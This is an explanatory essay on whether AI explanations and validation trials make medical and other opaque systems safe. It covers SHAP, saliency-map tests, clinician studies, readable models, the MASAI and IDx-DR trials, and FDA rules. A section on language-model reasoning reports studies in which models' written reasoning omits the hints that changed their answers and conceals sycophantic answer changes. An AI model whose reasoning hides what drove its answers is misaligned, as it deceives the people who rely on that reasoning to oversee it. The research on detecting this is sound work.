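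For data in tables, such as blood tests, many developers use SHAP, which takes the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the features. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10 percent on average but 30 percent for one patient, based on her blood pressure and how long she has had diabetes. The duration alone would raise the prediction to 16 percent, and blood pressure alone would raise it to 12. If the duration is added first, it contributes 6 points and blood pressure contributes the other 14. If blood pressure is added first, it contributes 2 points and the duration contributes 18. SHAP averages over the two orders, so the duration gets 12 points and blood pressure gets 8.

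Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually estimates the averages. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns that, as a result, two runs on the same case can identify different features as important.

### Tests of faithfulness

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of whether a heat map depends on what the network has learned. In one, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the map after each layer. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method's maps barely differ in either test, they cannot explain anything the network learned.

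The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed even when the researchers had randomised every layer. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird in one photograph remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training, and its pictures closely resembled some of the heat maps. A map that traced every vessel and haemorrhage in an eye could therefore convince an ophthalmologist even if the software had referred the patient for some other reason.

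Later researchers found problems with the tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that several other methods, including a version of SHAP, did respond to random weights, but noted that this depends on how testers randomise the weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites evidence that similarity scores for two maps can stay misleadingly high because some of the input's structure survives the randomisation. A method can therefore seem to fail partly because of how testers compare the maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still give users no useful information.

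A more direct test is to remove the highlighted pixels and see whether the output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, who removed these pixels and retrained the network. Several methods did about as badly as a random ranking of the pixels. Without retraining, the network's score may fall even if the hidden pixels did not matter, because a photograph with grey squares on it is unlike anything the network has learned from. The result also depends on the size of the squares and on what testers put in place of the missing pixels. A maker's claim that its heat maps are faithful therefore means little without the details of the test.

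### Written reasoning from language models

A language model's written reasoning is much easier to read than a heat map. To test whether the reasoning faithfully reports what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent.

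In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how cases are classified, as Young reports that three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

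*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such hints significantly more often than other models. But these models usually produce a long "thinking" text before the answer, and many users read only the answer, so they may not see the mention. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases where a hint changed the answer. The hint was mentioned in the thinking text but not in the answer in 55.4 percent of cases, and in neither in 11.8 percent. Someone who read only the answers would have seen no mention of the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

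In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. In their experiments with small models, at least 80 percent of cases failed the hint test. When they replaced the reasoning in failed cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20 percent of the time in many settings, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it left out the hint. When they let one model try 16 times, the chance that at least one attempt would mention a hint attributed to a professor rose to nearly 90 percent. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or took the form of black squares beside an answer.

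Leaving out a factor is different from giving a false reason, but the difference matters less for catching errors, because a reader cannot object to a factor that the text omits. Omissions would be less of a problem if models mostly left out harmless factors. In a logic-puzzle experiment cited by Young, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of the harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones. In Young's own study, however, when a model changed its answer to agree with the user, it acknowledged this in its reasoning only 53.9 percent of the time.

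### What clinicians do with explanations

Even a faithful explanation is useless if its reader doesn't notice what is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model used in three of those six. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

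| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0 percent |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models, with a 95 percent interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore does not rule out a moderate benefit, but even 7.2 points is well short of the full loss. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how this model's maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The problem was therefore visible in the maps, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have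 it. They were answering a survey, and might have taken more care with a real patient, but they would also have had less time.

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers must keep the predictions the same and change only the explanation. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) call for more studies of this kind that measure both whether people detect errors and whether they like the explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, includes one such experiment. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction, and to 88.5 percent with the heat map. The gain from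 adding the heat map, about seven more correct readings out of 875, was not statistically significant.

Other studies have found that explanations help. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations made clinicians more accurate, but the advice they received was always correct. Anything that persuades people to follow correct advice will raise their accuracy, even a meaningless explanation written confidently. Such a study cannot show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

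The best evidence that explanations help comes from an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's output. Hatherley and colleagues quote the experimenters as saying that experts with explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. But *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that radiologists with heat maps overruled wrong outputs less often.

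The accounts conflict on whether explanations help people catch errors, which matters most for safety because overall accuracy can rise while people get worse at catching errors. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. Without explanations, doctors accept 88 percent of its correct outputs and reject half of its wrong ones, so they are right in about 84 cases. With explanations, they accept 95 percent of the correct outputs but reject only 30 percent of the wrong ones. They are now right in about 88.5 cases, but they let through seven of the AI's ten errors instead of five. If those errors are missed cancers and the doctors' other mistakes are false alarms, patients may be worse off.

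Explanations might also prevent the opposite mistake, ignoring a system that is right. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) discusses software in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75 percent of arrests, and the software alone detected more, sooner. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers with the software did not recognise significantly more arrests than those without it, because they rarely acted properly on its alerts. Amann and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers did not trust it, perhaps because it gave many false alarms and no reasons. If an alert had included the caller's words that triggered it, a dispatcher might have been able to tell a real arrest from a false alarm, though the trial did not test this.

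### Readable models

Cynthia Rudin argues for building readable models instead, because explanations have faults. Hatherley and colleagues quote her argument, which Babic and colleagues also make, that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. This is true of an explanation that covers everything the model does, but an explanation of a single decision can be accurate without reproducing the whole model. In the dark spot example, integrated gradients correctly attributed the whole score to the spot, although this doesn't show how the model scores other images.

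Rudin's objection to heat maps is harder to answer. Heat maps show which parts of an image a network used, but not how it used them. A red patch over a bright area of the retina looks the same whether the network classified that area as a fatty deposit or as a harmless reflection. A doctor who sees a deposit there will probably assume that the network classified it as one too.

The pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death is the best-known example used to argue for readable models. An ordinary test would have missed its fault. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma died after intensive care, but 25 percent would have died if doctors had sent them home. A model trained on the hospitals' records learns to predict 5 percent. Developers usually test a model on records kept out of its training. But doctors at the same hospitals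 had sent those patients with asthma to intensive care too, so about 5 percent of them also died, and the model passes. The records don't show the 25 percent death rate, because no doctor sent these patients home.

Rich Caruana, a computer scientist on the project, has described how the team found the fault. They had trained several kinds of model on the same records, and a neural network made the most accurate predictions. They found the fault in a different model, made of readable rules, where one rule linked asthma to a lower risk. The team concluded that the network had learned the same pattern, and decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected the error about asthma, but the network might have contained other dangerous patterns that nobody knew to look for.

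A per-decision explanation might also have revealed the problem. A SHAP list could have shown that a patient's asthma lowered her predicted risk, and an alert doctor might have objected. But the doctor would have had to notice one line in a list during a busy shift, when the model was already in use. The developers read a rule that covered every patient with asthma, before the model had advised anyone. They also had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, because nothing in the data showed that the rule was wrong.

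The case is also a good reason to train a readable model on the same data as an opaque one, to look for faults, but it is weaker support for giving readable models to busy clinicians. Amann and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people can be less likely to notice errors in a transparent model than in an opaque one, possibly because they have too much information to process. They also note that a model stays readable only while it is fairly simple and uses few inputs. A photograph of an eye has thousands of pixels, which are hard to cover with a short list of rules.

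### Finding causes after an accident

Menon, Omar and colleagues note in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* that the main users of explanation tools are developers debugging their models. Unlike the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, developers can spend days on one failure, compare hundreds of cases and check an explanation by experiment. A clinician who saw three biased predictions might attach little importance to a heat map that highlighted bones, but a developer who saw the same pattern in 300 maps would probably investigate.

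Suppose a driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian at dusk, and a heat map of the last camera image highlights a bright shop window behind her. Engineers can test the hypothesis that the window caused the failure. They can darken it in the recording and run the software again to see whether the car brakes. They can also add bright windows to recordings of pedestrians for whom the car did brake. If the car brakes when the window is dark and fails to brake when they add a bright one, they have found a cause, even if the heat map highlighted the window only by chance. If neither change makes a difference, they have lost some time and can try another hypothesis.

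The engineers can then repair the fault, for example by training the software on more pictures of people in front of bright windows, or by adding a rule that slows the car when the camera faces strong light. Martens and colleagues list better training data and added guardrails among the ways explanations can improve a model. But Hatherley and colleagues cite a study which found that explanations may not reveal a model's reliance on misleading patterns in its data. Retraining can also cause new failures, because it changes weights throughout the network. A car retrained to brake for people in front of shop windows may also start to brake for reflections of people in the glass, so the engineers have to test the whole car again before it goes back on the road.

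## Clinical trials as a model for approving opaque systems

The case for testing opaque systems relies on a comparison with drugs such as aspirin. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not show until 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. That gap is 72 years, not the near-century in London's account. No regulator demanded trials of aspirin in 1899, whereas a new drug today has to pass them and meet several other requirements that the comparison with AI tends to leave out.

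### How a trial works without a mechanism

The ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, tested aspirin on 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. It randomly assigned them to take either aspirin or a placebo for a month. Within five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 people on aspirin had died of heart attacks, strokes or related causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on placebo.

Let $Y_i(1)$ be 1 if patient $i$ would die when given aspirin and 0 if she would survive, and let $Y_i(0)$ be the same for the placebo. The effect of aspirin is the average of $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$ over all the patients. Nobody can observe both numbers for one person, so investigators have to compare different people. If doctors had chosen who took aspirin, they might have picked the stronger patients, who would have died less often anyway. Random assignment removes any systematic link between the treatment and the patient's condition,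 including features that nobody has measured or even thought of. The death rate on placebo then estimates what would have happened to the aspirin group without aspirin:

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{804}{8587} - \frac{1016}{8600} = 0.0936 - 0.1181 = -0.0245$$

Bad luck could still have put more of the sickest patients in the placebo group. The standard error measures how large a difference luck typically produces:

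$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0936 \times 0.9064}{8587} + \frac{0.1181 \times 0.8819}{8600}} \approx 0.0047$$

The observed difference is more than five times its standard error, so luck is a very poor explanation. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.5 to 3.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Doctors knew by 1988 how aspirin works, but the calculation doesn't use that knowledge.

Investigators also have to choose their main outcome before they see the results. If a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, its chance of appearing to work on at least one of 20 independent outcomes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. The ISIS-2 investigators divided their patients by star sign to make the same point about subgroups, and aspirin appeared to slightly harm people born under Gemini or Libra.

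Software developers can mislead themselves in the same way, by trying many versions of a model or dropping awkward cases. In *The AI/ML Wars*, Mayo recalls a Duke University model that predicted which chemotherapy would suit each breast cancer patient. Doctors were using it before anyone had validated it properly, and its developers had left out data that did not fit. Mayo doubts that it was a black box in the usual sense, so a readable model would not have been enough to prevent the problem.

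### What drug approval requires besides a trial

A company first tests a new drug on cells and animals to find out which organs it damages and how quickly the body breaks it down. It then tries small, rising doses in perhaps 20 to 100 people. Trials in up to several hundred patients help the company choose a dose before it runs the large trials that most people think of as clinical trials. The factory has to make every batch to the same specification, and after approval the company must report suspected harms to the regulator. So even when nobody knows why a drug works, researchers usually know its exact composition, how long it stays in the blood and which side effects to watch for.

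Much of this has a counterpart in software. Tests on stored photographs resemble laboratory work, since they can eliminate a bad product before it reaches a patient. Choosing a cut-off resembles choosing a dose. If a network scores each eye from 0 to 1, the developer must decide what score triggers a referral. A lower cut-off finds more disease but raises more false alarms. A developer who picks the cut-off after seeing the trial's results can report a better trade-off between the two than clinics will get. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore fixed theirs before the IDx-DR trial began.

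Surveillance after approval matters because a trial reveals only the harms that appear in its patients while it lasts. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, is a well-known example. The FDA approved it in 1999. Its mechanism was understood, because Merck had designed it to block an enzyme involved in inflammation while sparing a related enzyme that protects the stomach. A trial called VIGOR then compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The rofecoxib group had about half as many serious stomach and gut problems, the outcome the trial was designed to measure. But 0.4 percent of that group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen group.

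VIGOR had no placebo group, so its figures could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Another trial, APPROVe, resolved the question while testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and other problems linked to blood clots affected 46 of the 1,287 people on rofecoxib and 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after millions of people had taken it.

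Both sides of the dispute about explanations can use this case. Rofecoxib harmed people even though its makers understood how it relieved pain, so an explanation did not guarantee safety. But knowledge of the body also produced an early warning. In 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found that drugs of this type reduce production of prostacyclin, which helps prevent clots, and suggested that the drugs might endanger the heart. A placebo-controlled trial later measured the danger they had identified.

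Voluntary reports from doctors are a weak way to detect a harm like this. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient has one has little reason to blame a painkiller. Missed eye disease is even harder to notice. A clinic that misses it may not learn of the mistake until the patient returns years later with damaged sight, and she may never return. Someone has to look for such errors deliberately, as Brant and colleagues did in India.

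### Where software differs from a drug

Software is easier to control than a drug in one respect, because every copy of a version is identical, while batches of a drug vary slightly. But a company can replace the software in a thousand clinics overnight, and it cannot alter a drug that patients already have at home. If every update needed a new trial, makers might leave known faults in place for months, but if none did, a product could gradually turn into something that nobody had tested. Regulators therefore have to decide which updates need a new trial, and the FDA now lets makers agree some changes in advance.

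An AI system's results also depend on local equipment. The maker of IDx-DR later paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the company funded a new study of this combination at eight primary care practices in 2023, with input from the FDA on the design. A tablet's effects vary between patients because of their age, kidneys or other medicines, but they do not depend on the clinic's equipment. Software can also fail to transfer between hospitals for reasons nobody anticipates, as happened with Epic's model for predicting sepsis.

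The largest difference between drugs and medical software is that most software does not act on the patient directly. A tablet acts once the patient swallows it, whatever her doctor thinks of it, but a warning on a screen has an effect only if someone reads it, believes it and can do something useful in response. Surgery is a closer comparison, because the result of an operation also depends on the surgeon's skill, the nurses and the hospital. Researchers do run randomised trials of operations, but they don't assume that a good result at one famous hospital will hold everywhere.

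The design of the trial also has to change. A doctor who has used a program on some patients may read later patients' scans differently even without it. Investigators can reduce this problem by assigning whole practices, instead of single patients, to use the program or do without it. Trials of driverless cars raise a difficulty that medical trials mostly avoid, because much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to take part. A city could randomly assign each passenger to a human driver or a driverless car, but it could not ask every pedestrian on the route for consent.

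### A test of accuracy: IDx-DR

For the non-randomised trial behind the approval of IDx-DR, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care practices between January and July 2017, and compared the software's result for each participant with the experts' grading. This design suits a question about accuracy because the software and the experts assess the same people, but it cannot show how a clinic's use of the software affects patients.

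IDx, the software's maker, paid for the trial. To keep the trial independent, an outside company locked the software, held the images and results, and denied IDx access to them until the end. The expert graders did not know what the software had found, and nobody analysed the results partway through.

The trial's success criterion was less strict than the paper's summary implies. The thresholds of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity were targets, and the statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent. After the planned statistical adjustments, the estimates were 87.2 percent for sensitivity and 90.7 percent for specificity. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the trial passed easily, but the true sensitivity could still be below the 85 percent target.

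The result also depends on who took part. To get enough cases, the investigators started recruiting people with high blood sugar partway through the trial, and these people made up 101 of the 198 participants with disease. The investigators corrected the specificity for this but not the sensitivity. If such patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see, the software may find a smaller share of cases in an ordinary clinic. Another ten people with disease had photographs that the software could not read. The sensitivity would have been 83 percent if a clinic had sent those ten home, missing 35 of 208 cases in all, and 88 percent if it had referred everyone with unreadable photographs.

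The software's errors were mostly in milder cases. It found 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight when the experts graded by photographs, and 47 of 51 when they also used a scan that measures swelling in the retina. These numbers are small, but they matter more for patient safety than the overall sensitivity does, because someone with moderate disease may still be treated in time if next year's exam finds it.

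A test of accuracy can support a claim about patients' outcomes if other studies show that accurate detection improves those outcomes. They largely do for diabetic retinopathy, where there is good evidence that early detection and treatment save sight. Abràmoff and colleagues note that the same evidence does not exist for glaucoma. We would therefore not know whether screening with an equally accurate glaucoma detector helps anyone. Even for retinopathy, detection may not lead to timely care. Some young people in Wolf and colleagues' trial did not see a specialist in time.

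Newer eye-screening products still undergo the same kind of test. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a rival system in more than 1,200 patients, again measuring its accuracy against expert readings.

### A randomised trial: MASAI

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms need both readers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.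 The trial therefore tested the whole system of software and radiologists, with at least one radiologist still reading every mammogram.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. These include cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be aggressive. Their rate reflects patients' outcomes much more closely than a comparison with expert readings would, though the trial did not measure deaths.

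The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided in advance to count the AI method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more. The upper limit of 1.18 narrowly meets that standard. The true rate could still be up to 18 percent higher with AI, or about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women.

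Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as fewer missed cancers, with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The counts are correct, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The trial showed that the AI method was not much worse on this outcome, but not that it was better. That finding is still valuable to a health service short of radiologists, because the AI method cut their reading work by 44 percent.

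The trial did find a significant rise in sensitivity, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, with the same specificity of 98.5 percent in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If $D$ is the number found at screening, $I$ the number of interval cancers and $s$ the sensitivity, then

$$s = \frac{D}{D+I}, \qquad D = \frac{sI}{1-s}$$

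This gives about 339 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29 percent increase that Lund University reports. Most of the improvement comes from these extra cancers, since the AI group would have had a sensitivity of 78 percent even with 93 interval cancers.

Whether finding the extra cancers was a benefit depends on how they would have developed if left undetected. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and finding one raises the sensitivity but exposes a woman to unnecessary treatment. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers, which can spread, so many of these women may well have benefited from earlier treatment. But if all 77 would have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had far fewer interval cancers than it did. Only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

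### Accurate software that did not help

A British trial, LungIMPACT, tested software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. Earlier studies had found high sensitivity and specificity for the software, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. In the trial, hospitals used it on randomly chosen weekdays. The 93,326 X-rays, from five groups of hospitals, included 558 cases of lung cancer. The median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 44 days with the software and 46 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*; summarised in Patient Safety Learning, *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*).

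The software did speed up the step it was built for. University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* gives the median time for a radiologist's report as 34 hours, down from 47. But patients still waited for CT scans and clinic appointments, and cancer stage at diagnosis was similar in both groups. The 13 hours saved are about 1 percent of 46 days. Even software that reported every X-ray instantly and perfectly would have saved only about two days. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports the investigators' conclusion that hospitals in this setting should not use AI to reorder the queue.

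LungIMPACT measured delays and the stage of the disease, which are closer to what matters to patients than accuracy is, though it did not measure survival. Explaining the software's decisions would not have changed the result, because the radiologists were not the main cause of the delay. A study on stored X-rays could not have predicted the result either, because it would not have included the time patients wait for appointments.

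Another British trial, TRICORDER, was hampered because doctors hardly used the product, a stethoscope with software that checks for heart failure and other heart problems. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* describes an earlier American study of 2,960 adults in which an AI stethoscope did fairly well. Given one person with a weak heart and one without, the software would rank the person with the weak heart as the higher risk about 85 percent of the time. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports that the TRICORDER investigators randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the stethoscopes and 109 to continue as usual.

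After a year, practices with the AI stethoscopes were no better at detecting heart failure than practices without them. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection artificial intelligence enabled stethoscope* reports a detection rate ratio of 0.94, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.02. The 972 users had recorded 12,725 examinations, about one each per month. The practices with the stethoscopes had some 700,000 registered patients, so fewer than 2% of them can have been examined with one.

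Patients examined with the stethoscope were more likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. The device may work, but doctors probably used it when they already suspected a heart problem, and such patients would have had more diagnoses anyway. Random assignment removes this bias only from the comparison between the two groups of practices. Because that comparison includes practices that received stethoscopes but didn't use them, it measures the effect of supplying the device rather than the effect of using it.

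Similar software can succeed where it fits better into ordinary care. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a randomised trial of 120 primary care teams with 22,641 patients. Some teams received a program's readings of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and the others did not. Doctors with the program diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1 percent of patients, compared with 1.6 percent for doctors without it, while ordering about as many ultrasound scans of the heart. The trial did not show whether the additional diagnoses helped patients live longer or feel better.

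### Loss of skill among users

Software can also change the people who work with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after.

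The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors who had used AI with doctors who had not, so it does not establish the obvious interpretation, that the doctors had come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients may have differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The result is more worrying because the later group contained more men, who have adenomas more often than women. However, the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall. The study measured detection, not later cancers or deaths.

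*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of patients at the start and 27.2 percent at the end. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment, their final rate was no different from their starting rate.

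For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian interval runs from 24 percent lower odds of finding a growth to 12 percent higher. This excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31 percent, but not a smaller one. The two teams also tested different products and counted different growths. The doctors in Poland switched between working with and without the software, while those in Norway stopped using it completely for the last phase. Doctors who expect to use the software again soon may behave differently from those who know it is gone, although neither study tested this. So far, the evidence that doctors lose skill is mixed, but the danger is plausible.

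If using AI makes doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, trials can overstate its benefit. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 percent of patients before they first use AI. After a few months with it, they find them in 28 percent of patients when it is on and 22 percent when it is off. A trial started then would show a benefit of six percentage points, although patients are no better off than before the doctors used AI. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility about earlier trials, but Zhou replies that nobody can judge it without knowing whether the doctors in each comparison group had already used AI. Drug trials rarely have this problem, because giving a drug to one patient does not usually make another patient's untreated illness worse.

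Loss of skill also weakens the fallback if a hospital plans for its doctors to take over when the software fails. Testing the software alone cannot show whether they can still do the work unaided. Investigators could include planned days without the software, as the Norwegian team did, and count the doctors' results on those days when judging the system's safety.

### What the FDA asks for

American law sets different standards for drugs and devices. The maker of a new drug must provide substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug works. The maker of a high-risk device must give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, usually with clinical data. Most makers of medical AI use an easier route, called 510(k), by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial. If a device of low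 or moderate risk has no such predecessor, its maker can use the De Novo route, as the maker of IDx-DR did. Makers of later eye-screening products can claim equivalence to IDx-DR. The device routes generally don't require a randomised trial showing that patients do better, so the FDA usually has much less evidence for medical AI than for a new drug.

Some software needs no FDA review because in 2016 Congress excluded certain programs that support clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, a program must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, a criterion that the training organisation CITI Program describes as a bright line. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the other three. The program must work with medical information, whether or not it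 is about a patient, and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

This last criterion reverses the argument for validation, because the law does not require the maker of a program to show the FDA any test results if clinicians can check the program's reasons. For example, a program might compare a patient's record with a published guideline, recommend a drug and display the passage it relied on. A doctor can read the passage and disagree. If a programmer has entered the wrong limit for patients with kidney disease, the doctor is supposed to catch the mistake. IDx-DR does not qualify for this exemption because it analyses images.

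The FDA reissued its interpretation of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in a version dated January 29 that replaced one from January 6 (reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). For a program to qualify for the exemption, and so skip the FDA's review of its tests, the FDA recommends that its maker state the program's intended use, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and validated, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The guidance does not require a heat map or a list of features for each recommendation the program makes.

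The FDA has also removed most of the wording under which software for time-critical decisions automatically lost the exemption, according to an article in the National Law Review. The agency will now consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can really review the basis for the software's recommendation. This is sensible, since a doctor with 30 seconds cannot check much, however good the explanation.

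But the exemption still assumes that clinicians use the time they have to check recommendations. Jabbour and colleagues found that heat maps recovered little of the accuracy that clinicians lost to biased predictions. The result does not transfer directly, because their software read X-rays and would not have been exempt, and a quoted guideline is easier to check than a heat map. But it does show that clinicians who are given a basis for a recommendation may still miss its errors. An exempt program can go on sale without anyone measuring how often clinicians catch its errors. A hospital can measure this by giving its doctors test cases with some wrong recommendations mixed in and counting how many of those they reject.

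## How much failure-free testing a safety claim needs

If a hospital's doctors reject all 60 wrong recommendations in a set of test cases, their true miss rate could still be nearly 5 percent. Similarly, when 81 out of 81 eye exams were completed, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 4.5 percent. The same arithmetic determines how long a driverless car or an aircraft computer must run without failure to support a claim about its safety, and for some claims that is longer than anyone can wait.

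### The zero-failure bound

If each trial has a probability $p$ of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants confidence $C$ sets this chance equal to $1-C$ and solves for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{n}$$

The approximation works when $p$ is small, because $\ln(1-p)$ is then close to $-p$. At 95 percent confidence, $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996, so the bound is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99 percent it is $4.6/n$.

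A 95 percent confidence level does not mean that the failure rate of a system that passes the test has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound. That chance also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test.

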